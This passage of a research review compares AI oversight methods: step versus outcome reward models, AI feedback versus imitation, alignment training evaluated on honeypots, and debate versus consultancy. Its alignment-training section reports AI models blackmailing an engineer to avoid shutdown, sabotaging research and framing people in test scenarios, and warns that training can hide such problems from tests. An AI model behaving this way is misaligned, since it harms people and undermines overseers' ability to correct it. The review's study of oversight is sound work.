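For the wider comparison, Lee and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with ten answer options. They trained both scoring models on the same 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions, all written by Llama 3.1 8B and not selected for convincing mistakes. The outcome labels came from the answer key. For the step labels, Llama 3.1 70B identified the first bad step in each solution, given the question and the correct answer.

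These are the shares of right answers in best-of-16, for solutions from five generators:

| Generator | Majority vote | Scoring ORM | Scoring PRM | Critiquing ORM | Critiquing PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
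| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The two scoring models are never more than 0.8 points apart, so the step labels added almost nothing. This result is useful to a developer who has an answer key and would otherwise pay for step labels of this quality.

This result doesn't show that step labels stop helping outside mathematics, because several other things changed along with the subject. The solutions were no longer selected in a way that favoured the PRM. The ORM was now trained on final answers, which the experimenters also used to grade the test. The step labels came from Llama instead of people. Llama was instructed to reject steps that were hard to verify or led to a dead end, so it could mark a sound but poorly explained step as bad.

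Label quality seems to have mattered a little. After Gemini 2.0 Flash relabelled the steps, replacing about 60% of the labels, the scoring PRM's best-of-16 result on Llama 3.1 8B's solutions rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, which is 1.2 points above the scoring ORM. The new labels didn't help when there were only two or four solutions to choose from.

The critiquing ORM was the best of the four with every generator, but its lead over the scoring models doesn't show that outcome labels are better. It was trained on critiques written by QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, and it took over 100 times as long to judge each solution. The critiquing PRM had the same training advantage and most of the extra judging time, so comparing the two critiquing models is a better test of outcome supervision against step supervision. The ORM beat the PRM by 2 to 6 points.

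### A filter that removed long solutions

However, the two critiquing models were trained on different sets of critiques. Lee and colleagues had QwQ-32B write four critiques of every training solution and kept only those that agreed with the labels. They took the PRM's filter from *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which used it to train a critiquing PRM on just 1,000 critiques of PRM800K solutions.

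An outcome critique has to match only one label, while a step critique has to match every label up to the first wrong step, which is harder in a long solution. If a critic agrees with each step label 95% of the time, independently, it matches all the labels on a correct five-step solution 77% of the time and on a correct 20-step solution 36% of the time. The filter therefore tends to discard step critiques of long solutions.

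In the 14 subjects, 171,780 outcome critiques but only 94,156 step critiques remained after filtering. Filtering also changed the distribution of lengths. Lee and colleagues measured the change with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the lengths in one set would have to shift to match those in another. Before filtering, the distance between the training and test solutions was 0.2 steps. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the outcome critiques and 3.1 for the step critiques. The mismatch was largest in engineering, where the distance for the step critiques was 12.7.

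A filter meant to give the PRM clean data left it with fewer, unrepresentative examples. Lee and colleagues think this is why the critiquing PRM did badly. Across the 14 subjects, its gain over majority voting was smaller where the length mismatch was greater (correlation −0.63). But the filter creates the largest mismatch in subjects with long solutions, where a step-by-step critic may struggle anyway.

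They also tried to repair the data by using Gemini's step labels or by relaxing the filter. The relaxed filter accepted a critique that approved every step of a right answer and, it appears, one that rejected at least one step of a wrong answer.

| Critiquing model | Critiques kept | Length mismatch (steps) | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 51.1% | 0.5 | 70.0% |
| PRM | 28.0% | 3.1 | 64.3% |
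| PRM, Gemini's labels | 44.0% | 3.3 | 64.8% |
| PRM, relaxed filter | 45.5% | 2.0 | 64.8% |

The relaxed filter restored most of the missing critiques, but the PRM improved by only half a point, so the shortage of critiques explains little of the gap. The length mismatch could still explain some of the gap, since the relaxed filter removed only a third of the mismatch.

The relaxed filter also no longer checks whether a critique locates the mistake correctly. Both models in that comparison therefore learned, in effect, from critiques chosen by final answer, yet the PRM still trailed by five points. This suggests that the critique's form, which judges each step and stops at the first one it rejects, lowered the PRM's score more than the step labels did.

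The pipeline discarded critiques for reasons besides disagreement with the step labels. In engineering, relaxing the filter raised the share kept only from 13.5% to 14.1%. The pipeline also dropped critiques that were longer than 8,192 tokens or had no readable verdict, and it balanced the "Yes" and "No" examples. The token limit would tend to exclude long solutions.

The same kind of filter can be harmless or even useful elsewhere. In mathematics, it reduced the difference in length between the step critiques and the test solutions from 2.8 steps to 1.6, and Khalifa and colleagues call it crucial to their PRM's performance. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three filters for training a PRM to supervise AI agents that analyse data. One filter scored highest in best-of-4, with 38.0% against 37.1% for unfiltered data. In best-of-16, the unfiltered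 data scored highest, with 40.9% against 39.3% to 40.0% for the three filters. These differences are small, but they are a reason to report results with and without a filter, especially when only one side of a comparison has been filtered heavily.

### Long solutions and recovered mistakes

Lee and colleagues also blame the way a PRM's errors add up over a long solution. Their theorem puts the expected squared error in the logarithm of its score at no less than

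(σ² − 2kρ)T,

where T is the number of steps, σ² is the average variance of the error per step, and ρ limits how strongly errors up to k steps apart can cancel out. If σ² is 0.04, k is 1 and ρ is 0.01, the minimum is 0.1 for five steps and 0.6 for thirty.

The matching result, that an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit, is less informative than it looks because it assumes the variance of that error is limited. A real ORM may also be less accurate on long solutions. The theorem multiplies the step scores, whereas the experiments used the lowest step score as the solution's score.

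The best-of-N results partly support the argument. The critiquing PRM's gain over majority voting was smaller in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but the scoring PRM's gain was almost unrelated to solution length (−0.06).

A related explanation is that PRMs penalize solutions that recover from a mistake. Lee and colleagues tested this on what they call "aha" solutions, the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. The PRMs did particularly badly on these, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones.

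These same 521 solutions count as false positives when the aim is sound reasoning. Some may really recover from an error, but others reach the right answer through an uncorrected error. A PRM should reject those, so larger PRMs would do worse on this test if they were better at spotting errors.

Recoveries are easier to identify in data analysis. An agent may guess the name of a column in a file, get an error message and then look up the right name. Qiu and colleagues found that existing PRMs gave such steps low scores even when the final answer was correct. Their own PRM gives correct steps a score of 1, correctable errors 0.5 and errors that ruin the attempt 0. Adding the middle score raised best-of-16 accuracy from 39.8% to 40.9%. The rule for labelling correctable errors can therefore affect a comparison between step and outcome labels, even if everyone agrees which steps contain errors.

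### What the step labels added in ToolComp

The PRM led by much more in *ToolComp*, scoring 42.7% against 23.9% with the base generator and 60.3% against about 49% with the fine-tuned one.

Both reward models were trained on GPT-4o's corrections to Llama's attempts at using tools. The ORM trained on 11,654 pairs of an original attempt and its fully corrected version. The PRM trained on 14,932 pairs of a rejected step and its replacement, both following the same earlier steps. An attempt counted as the worse one if GPT-4o had changed anything in it, so the ORM's labels didn't directly record whether the answer was right.

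The PRM's pairs show both where a mistake is and what a better step would have been in the same situation. The ORM has to learn which differences matter between two long attempts that may diverge after the first correction. This is a real advantage of step supervision, but it depends on having a model that can write good corrections. Labelling steps as correct or incorrect would not provide the same advantage.

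The PRM's lead also depended on how the researchers turned step scores into a score for the whole attempt:

| Scoring rule | PRM's accuracy with the fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
| Average | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
| Product | 23.1% |

Under any of the last three rules, the PRM would have lost to the ORM by more than 20 points. The researchers also tried four ways of labelling a step, which gave results from 45.7% to 60.3%. They compared all these options on the benchmark itself, and the ORM had no equivalent choices. Choosing the best of several PRMs by their test results inflates the PRM's score, although a gap this large between scoring rules is unlikely to be due to chance.

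The highest-scoring step tended to come late in the attempt, when the agent had most of the information it needed. The winning PRM may therefore have mainly measured how well an attempt ended. Taking the highest score also avoids the accumulation of errors that Lee and colleagues describe, since one low score on a sound step does no harm. This could help explain why the PRM's advantage in *ToolComp* was largest on questions that needed 9 to 12 steps, the reverse of the pattern across the 14 subjects.

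### What the step rewards added on GSM8K

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two kinds of supervision in reinforcement learning without a trained reward model. They trained a 500-million-parameter model on the same GSM8K problems with the same settings each time, changing only the reward.

| Reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
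| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% |

The outcome reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in GSM8K's reference solution, with a penalty for writing far more steps than the reference. In the pencil problem, the reference calculations would give 60, 42, 18 and 36. The faulty solution gives 60, 42, 28 and 56, so it would get a step reward of 0.5 and an outcome reward of 0.

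The step reward therefore used a complete worked solution to each problem, while the outcome reward used only the solution's last line. A developer with only an answer key could not calculate the step reward. It also depended on agreement with that particular solution, so a valid alternative method could score badly. The experiment used the same problems and training settings for both rewards, but the step reward was based on more information.

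This kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem, here five, and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all five are wrong, their outcome rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. That happens 33% of the time on a problem the model solves in 20% of attempts, and 77% of the time on one it solves in 5%. Partial credit from step rewards helps because it can still distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one. But the reward formula produces one number for the whole attempt, so the benefit need not come from showing the model which step was wrong.

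Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once and warn that the ten-point gap is indicative rather than statistically confirmed. The mixture with 10% step reward had a lower result than outcomes alone. They suggest that conflicting rewards could be the cause, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain it.

The reasoning did not improve along with the answers. On 45 test questions, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-rewarded model and 56% before training. The step-rewarded model also matched the reference calculations in 64% of steps, compared with 77% for the outcome-rewarded model, even though it had been trained to match them. The sample is small, but the results contradict the paper's abstract, which says step rewards make reasoning more valid.

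Qiu and colleagues also found that data-analysis agents performed better when trained with both step and outcome rewards than with outcome rewards alone. The step rewards came from a PRM that could run code to check an agent's work and was trained on another language model's labels. As on GSM8K, the step rewards supplied information that the outcome rewards lacked.

### What outcome labels can teach in principle

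Experiments can show that a particular ORM learned less than a particular PRM, but not whether outcome labels contain enough information to do better. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* addresses that question by converting total rewards into step rewards. The learner uses half its data to find a reward function whose step rewards add up to the observed totals. It uses that function to fill in the step rewards in the other half, and can then apply any method designed for step-labelled data.

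Suppose we use the estimated step rewards to predict how well a new policy (a way of choosing steps) will do. With high probability, the error in its expected total reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled attempts, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C is the state-action concentrability, the largest ratio between how often the new policy makes a choice in some situation and how often the training data contain it. If the new policy makes a certain choice 10% of the time and the data contain it 0.5% of the time, C is at least 20.

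Earlier analyses used the same ratio for whole attempts, where it can be exponentially larger. The paper concludes that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. It suggests that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training algorithms.

For language models, this improvement over earlier analyses normally disappears, because a model's situation is the whole text so far and only one sequence of steps can produce a given text. The two ratios are then equal. Best-of-N picks one of N samples, which can make any solution at most N times as likely as before, so C is at most N if the training solutions are random samples from the same generator. But C has no upper limit if the selection rule never chooses some kinds of solution, as in OpenAI's loop. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an ORM trained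 on PRM800K.

The factors that depend on H can also be large. When solutions double in length, the learner needs eight times as many attempts to keep the bound the same. This is only an upper limit on the attempts needed, but "no harder" in this sense still allows for a difference that would matter to a developer.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the estimated rewards will show where a mistake is. It limits the error in expected total reward, and many sets of step rewards have the same totals. Giving all the reward to the last step can fit the data as well as penalising the first mistake. An ORM could therefore be excellent at choosing solutions but of little use for finding which step to check.

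### Credit assignment after the theorem

Lightman and colleagues attributed their small-scale result to credit assignment, because a PRM's training labels mark where the mistake is, while with an ORM the location has to be inferred. The theorem is compatible with this explanation but narrows it. If the training solutions cover the cases that matter, enough outcome labels will provide the information needed to choose good solutions, so the ORM's difficulty must come from having too few solutions or from using them inefficiently.

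The two possibilities would lead to different results as the dataset grows. If the ORM had too few solutions, it should catch up. OpenAI's small PRM was still ahead at 200 solutions per problem, the most OpenAI tried. That doesn't rule out the ORM catching up with more data, since the bound grows with the cube of the solution's length. Lee and colleagues found some evidence that the amount of data matters. When they trained on one subject at a time instead of all 14, both scoring models got much worse, the ORM slightly more so.

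If the training method is at fault, a better method should get more out of the same outcome labels. The critiquing ORM fits this prediction, since it used only final answers as labels and beat every PRM across the 14 subjects. But it also received a good deal of information about individual steps from another model, QwQ-32B, whose critiques examined the reasoning and often pointed out mistakes. The final answers filtered out critiques with the wrong verdict. Human step labels have less to add where a model can find mistakes this well, and should matter most on problems where the available critics can't tell which step is wrong.

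## The same distortion in AI feedback, alignment training and debate

When researchers compare oversight methods outside mathematics, the data also often differ along with the method. In work on chatbots, the winning method used a stronger AI model than the losing method did. In alignment training, one method's data closely resembled the test. In debate experiments, the experimenters set how often the rival method started from a wrong answer.

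### Feedback from a stronger model than the demonstrations

A strong language model can help train a weaker one by writing responses for it to imitate. It can also act as a critic, comparing pairs of responses so that the developer can train the weaker model towards the preferred ones. Developers of open chatbots often used imitation first and AI feedback second, and the feedback stage brought large improvements. But the responses to imitate in popular datasets came from GPT-3.5, while the critic was usually GPT-4, a much stronger model. The improvements could have come from the feedback or simply from using GPT-4.

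To find out, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write its own responses to about 46,000 instructions that GPT-3.5 had already answered. They then compared imitation on all the instructions with a feedback pipeline:

1. They trained a model to imitate the teacher's responses to 10% of the instructions.
2. For each of the other instructions, they paired a response from the teacher with one from the newly trained model.
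3. The critic chose the better response in each pair.
4. They trained the model on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model.

Sharma and colleagues wanted to test AI feedback under the most favourable conditions. Using only a small share of the responses for imitation did their pipeline little harm, because imitating more than 10% hardly improved the model they checked. The pipeline also benefited from using pairs that included a teacher's response, which produced better models than the usual method of comparing two responses from the model in training.

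| Demonstrations | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all instructions | none | baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% | GPT-4, 90% | large gain, in some cases over 10 points |
| GPT-4, all instructions | none | as good as the row above, or better |
| GPT-4, 10% | GPT-4, 90% | little or no better than GPT-4 demonstrations alone |

The gain in the second row held for every base model except Llama 7B, which improved only modestly. The pattern was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. Anyone comparing only the first two rows, as earlier work in effect did, would credit feedback with an improvement that developers could also have got by replacing the demonstrations.

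Sharma and colleagues still tuned the two pipelines unequally, trying three learning rates for imitation but only one for DPO. A better-tuned feedback stage might have gained more, although it would have had a large gap to close in the last row.

### An example with 100 actions

Sharma and colleagues use a toy problem to explain how imitation can win. A model chooses among 100 possible actions, each with a true reward. A strong teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of reward and a weak student's on the 40th. One learner imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The other receives correct preference labels on 500,000 pairs of the student's actions, fits a reward function r to them and chooses action a with probability proportional to

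π(a) × exp(r(a)/β),

where π(a) is the student's original probability of choosing it and β, set at 0.1, limits how far the learner moves from its starting point.

The imitator earned a higher average reward. The learner with feedback improved on the student but stayed well below the teacher, because the student had hardly ever tried the best actions. Suppose the student picks an excellent action once in 100,000 attempts, and that action's reward is 0.3 higher than a typical action's. Feedback makes the excellent action about 20 times (e³) as likely relative to the typical one, but the learner still picks it only about once in 5,000 attempts. A smaller β would raise this probability further, but the learner would then also exploit errors in the fitted reward function.

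This explains the results with GPT-3.5 demonstrations better than those with GPT-4 demonstrations. In the toy problem, both actions in a pair come from the student. When GPT-4 was the teacher in the real pipeline, every pair included a GPT-4 response, so good responses were not scarce. The gain was more likely missing because the critic would usually prefer GPT-4's response, so its choice would add little to what the model could learn by imitating that response.

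The base model also limited how much feedback could help. Mistral 7B won 68.5% of its comparisons after training on preferences between Llama 7B's responses, and 71.1% after training on preferences between responses from its own fine-tuned version. Llama 7B won only 47.6% with Mistral's data and 45.0% with its own.

### One model as critic and evaluator

GPT-4 also judged the results. The trained models answered 805 new instructions, and GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, using the same prompt it had used to produce the training labels. In the experiments with Claude as critic, Claude was also the judge.

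Sharma and colleagues expected this arrangement to favour feedback, because feedback trains a model on the same preferences that the test measures, so they found imitation's success more surprising. An ORM trained on final answers has a similar advantage when the test checks final answers.

But the arrangement may have favoured imitation even more. In their preference-leakage study, Li, Sun and colleagues found that judges favoured students trained on the judges' own text much more than students trained on the judges' preferences. The models that imitated GPT-4 had learned from its text on every instruction, while the feedback models had learned from GPT-3.5's text and GPT-4's choices. Repeating the experiment with Claude in every role doesn't remove this bias, but having Claude judge the GPT-4 imitators and GPT-4 judge the Claude imitators would have reduced it.

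This bias is a smaller problem for the finding that feedback adds almost nothing to GPT-4's demonstrations than for the finding that imitation beats feedback in the usual pipeline. Both pipelines in the first comparison learned from GPT-4's text, so the judge's bias was less likely to favor one of them.

### When weak responses reverse the result

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) later supported the idea that DPO depends heavily on the quality of the preferred responses. It found that improving them consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected responses mattered less. It also showed that a version of DPO that collects new responses during training effectively amounts to imitating the preferred responses.

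However, imitation loses when the available responses are worse than what the model can already write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took a public preference dataset and removed the responses from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They then trained two Llama models on what was left, either by imitating the preferred responses or by DPO on the same pairs. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

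| Model | Before training | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The pairs helped because the difference between the two responses showed how to improve, even though neither was good enough to copy. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the 8B model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, and its average rose to 64.3. With the preferences reversed, the average fell to 63.2, so the gain did not come from DPO training in general.

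They also rebuilt the preference data behind Tülu 3, a leading open model. The original recipe used responses from large models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. They instead used no judge and always labelled a 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Their version matched the original on 11 benchmarks. Once the preferred responses reached a fairly low standard, the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected responses mattered most. This seems to conflict with the finding that rejected responses matter little, though the two papers may have studied different ranges of quality.

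Neither imitation nor preference training is better in general. Strong demonstrations favour imitation and weak pairs favour preference training, so an experimenter can largely determine which method does better by choosing the dataset. The strength of the critic may matter less than Sharma and colleagues supposed, since Tao and Li got nearly the same results from three small labelling models of very different sizes.

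Richer feedback might also do better than a choice between two responses. *MulFeRL* (2026) used GPT-4o either to write demonstrations or to comment on a model's failed attempts, at about the same API cost. The comments led to better results than the demonstrations in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. But the pipeline with comments also used a verifier to identify the revised attempts that succeeded, which may explain some of its advantage.

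Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their result to human feedback, whose benefits over imitation are well documented. People usually find it easier to recognise a good response than to write one, and a hurried annotator may write worse responses than they would pick in a comparison. For a language model, comparing two responses can take more compute than generating one, because it has to process both.

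### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic found in 2025 that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Its main test used three kinds of "honeypot", a scenario that offers the AI an unethical way to reach its goal. The three kinds involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

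The direct approach was to train on similar scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Training on these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated responses with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation.

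They also tried data that looked quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
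| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that reasons help. The AI behaved well in every transcript in both datasets, the scenarios were of the same kind, and the results were similar when each dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts. The 3% comes from the best of several instructions, so it may slightly overstate the benefit.

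On the honeypots alone, the largest test-like dataset did as well as the advice data. But in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while direct training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it can hide a problem from the test without solving it. The honeypots made the direct method look better than it was, much as grading best-of-8 by final answers hid how few errors some reward models could find.

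### What the advice data had besides principles

The advice data also went through more editing. Claude reviewed each finished conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to follow it more closely. Without this step, misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19%, barely better than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step instead, in which Claude improved the user's message, raised misbehaviour only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

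The 19% came from training on advice responses that had not been rewritten but had still been generated with instructions based on the constitution. Test-like scenarios whose responses had been generated with instructions, but not rewritten in this way, gave 3%. So without the rewriting, the advice data did much worse on the honeypots than the test-like data, although there was also only about a tenth as much of it. The advice data's advantage may come from the rewriting, from being unlike the test, or from the combination. Training on test-like scenarios with the same rewriting, and then running the audit, would help separate these explanations.

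A comparison of released models supports the same conclusion, though it is less controlled because the models differ in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to be about blackmail. To see whether the format mattered, they turned each document into a conversation with the same content and trained separate models on the conversations. The models trained on documents were better at recalling facts about the constitution, but their advantage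 was less clear on open-ended questions about values. They point out that recall tests suit documents and open-ended tests suit conversations, so the choice of test affected the size of the gap.

Small details of the data can matter too. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to harmful requests without changing the requests. The tools were useless for answering the requests, but the model improved faster on the honeypots, where the AI does use tools. If only one of two competing datasets included such descriptions, its oversight method would get credit for the improvement they caused.

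A model's earlier training is another possible confound. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different set of principles, and then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models adopted different values. A ranking of fine-tuning datasets may therefore hold only for models with similar earlier training.

### An adviser who has to defend the wrong answer

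In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the adviser an answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong.

This choice affects the result a great deal. If the adviser defends the right answer on a share p of questions, the judge's accuracy is

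p × a + (1 − p) × b,

where a is the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right and b is its accuracy when the adviser is wrong. Suppose a is 90% and b is 30%. With p at 50%, the judge is right 60% of the time. If the adviser can choose its side and picks the right answer 84% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time. A debate that gives 70% accuracy would win the first contest by 10 points and lose the second by 10.

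In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both versions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the adviser and the debaters, and four models of varying strength served as judges. With assigned answers, debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. For the version with a choice, which they call open consultancy, they reused the assigned-answer conversations. They asked the adviser model each question directly and kept the conversations in which its assigned answer matched the one it gave. It chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without a text and 71% of questions with images.

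Debate then lost its advantage. On questions about a text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the best judge did about equally well with both methods, and weaker judges did worse with debate. The consultancy conversations came from the same pool as before, so the change was due entirely to which ones were counted.

Debate kept one advantage over open consultancy, in that judges were much better at noticing when the AI had chosen the wrong answer. In open consultancy, they tended to agree with the adviser whether it was right or wrong, so using such judges to train the adviser could reinforce its mistakes. Judges also did worse with an adviser that had chosen the wrong answer than with one that had been assigned it, probably because a capable model chooses wrongly on harder questions. This means b changes along with p, so changing p alone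 in the formula gives only a rough prediction.

### Which adviser is the right baseline

Kenton and colleagues wrote that consultancy with assigned answers is probably a weak baseline. It is meant to imitate a worst case in which human feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Fabien Roger had proposed the alternative in *Open consultancy*, an online post from 2024. He argued that regular consultancy is like a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so beating it is not much of an achievement. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, training an adviser to be convincing should also teach it to choose the true answer, even if it is inclined to deceive. A commenter objected that this may fail when the judge lacks expertise. An AI could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept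 it, whichever it was. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to compare them.

The experiment in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* doesn't settle this dispute, because Kenton and colleagues didn't train the adviser to be convincing. Roger made a similar point in the online discussion of the paper. His questions there also led the team to look for bugs and correct its results for open consultancy.

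Assigning advisers the wrong answer half the time also makes greater adviser skill look harmful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. If an adviser is usually right, agreeing with it more often could make judges more accurate.

Studies with human judges have used the same design. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to assess claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The adviser was right half the time, so it was less accurate than the people it advised. The result is relevant to a deceptive or unreliable AI, but much less relevant to one that usually gets such claims right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states this condition when it reports debate's advantage,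 which many summaries of this research fail to do.

### What the judge can see

Debate's best early results came from tests in which the judge couldn't read the text the questions were about. Quanta Magazine reported that in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, AI judges reached the right answer 76% of the time after debates between models optimised to be persuasive, and 54% of the time without a debate. But the debaters could quote from the text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. According to Kenton and colleagues, the quotations alone helped judges more than the quotations and arguments together. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the quotations rather than the debate.

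In their own experiment, debate also beat having the judge answer alone without the text, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the text worked better than debate. On questions without a text, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 improved significantly as a judge, but the weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate.

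*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both of these advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, and the adviser always defended its own answer. In the paper's version of debate, a critic also read the answer and could agree or disagree with it. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check.

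| Debater | Judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate can therefore outperform a fairer baseline, but not with every pair of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only five pairs.

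With a simpler prompt for the judge, consultancy improved and debate's lead on the first pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Adding a second independent adviser did not close that gap, so debate's lead didn't come just from using more computing power, though the researchers didn't run this check on the logic puzzles. Later rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique.

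The leads are also measured in macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers and a score for recognising wrong ones. Qwen3.5-122B solves about 74% of the programming problems on its own, so wrong answers are a minority of cases, but recognising them counts for half of the score. Debate helped mostly with wrong answers, raising the score for them by 21 to 25 points on the three successful pairs and the score for right answers by 4 to 7. Equal weighting is reasonable if rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, but it has some of the same effect as making the adviser wrong half the time.

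### Which questions and judges count

Some experiments use only questions on which two advisers disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) did this to compare debate with a protocol in which the advisers try to resolve their disagreement. The new protocol did better than debate in 10 of 12 conditions. On one set of questions, though, showing the judge the two advisers' separate answers, with no interaction between them, worked best.

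This selection focuses the test on questions where the protocols can make a difference, much as OpenAI focused its labelling on convincing mistakes. But it also removes every question on which both advisers make the same mistake, and a protocol based on disagreement would miss those mistakes. If advisers disagree on 30% of questions and a protocol improves accuracy by 10 points on those, it adds only 3 points overall.

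The choice of judges matters as well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate did not outperform consultancy overall, but that the two had opposite effects on different groups of judges:

| Judges' starting point | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| Erroneous | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

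When half the judges start out grounded, final accuracy is 50.8% for debate and 48% for consultancy. Debate wins by 76.4% to 64.2% if 80% of the judges start out grounded, but consultancy wins by 31.8% to 25.1% if only 20% do. The two methods tie at about 41%, so whoever recruits the judges can unintentionally determine which method wins.

### Which contests have an independent test

In the small-scale mathematics experiment, the model that labelled the training data did not grade the results, which is an important safeguard. The other comparisons vary in whether they separate these two roles.

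| Contest | Source of the training data or labels | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels against outcome labels | OpenAI's large PRM | answer key |
| AI feedback against imitation | GPT-4 or Claude | preferences of the same model |
| Test-like scenarios against advice | Claude | honeypots and a separate automated audit |
| Debate against a single adviser | no training | answer key or program |

The comparison between feedback and imitation is the least independent because GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, labelled the pairs and judged the results. Its preferences could have affected the outcome at every stage. The study by Geng and colleagues is closer to the mathematics experiments, because many of its benchmarks, such as those for mathematics and general knowledge, have fixed answers.

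The audit of Claude is independent of the test-like training scenarios, so it could show that direct training hadn't generalised. If a related model does the scoring, the audit is less independent of Claude's own view of good behaviour. Human reviewers could check a random sample of the audit's verdicts for each training method.

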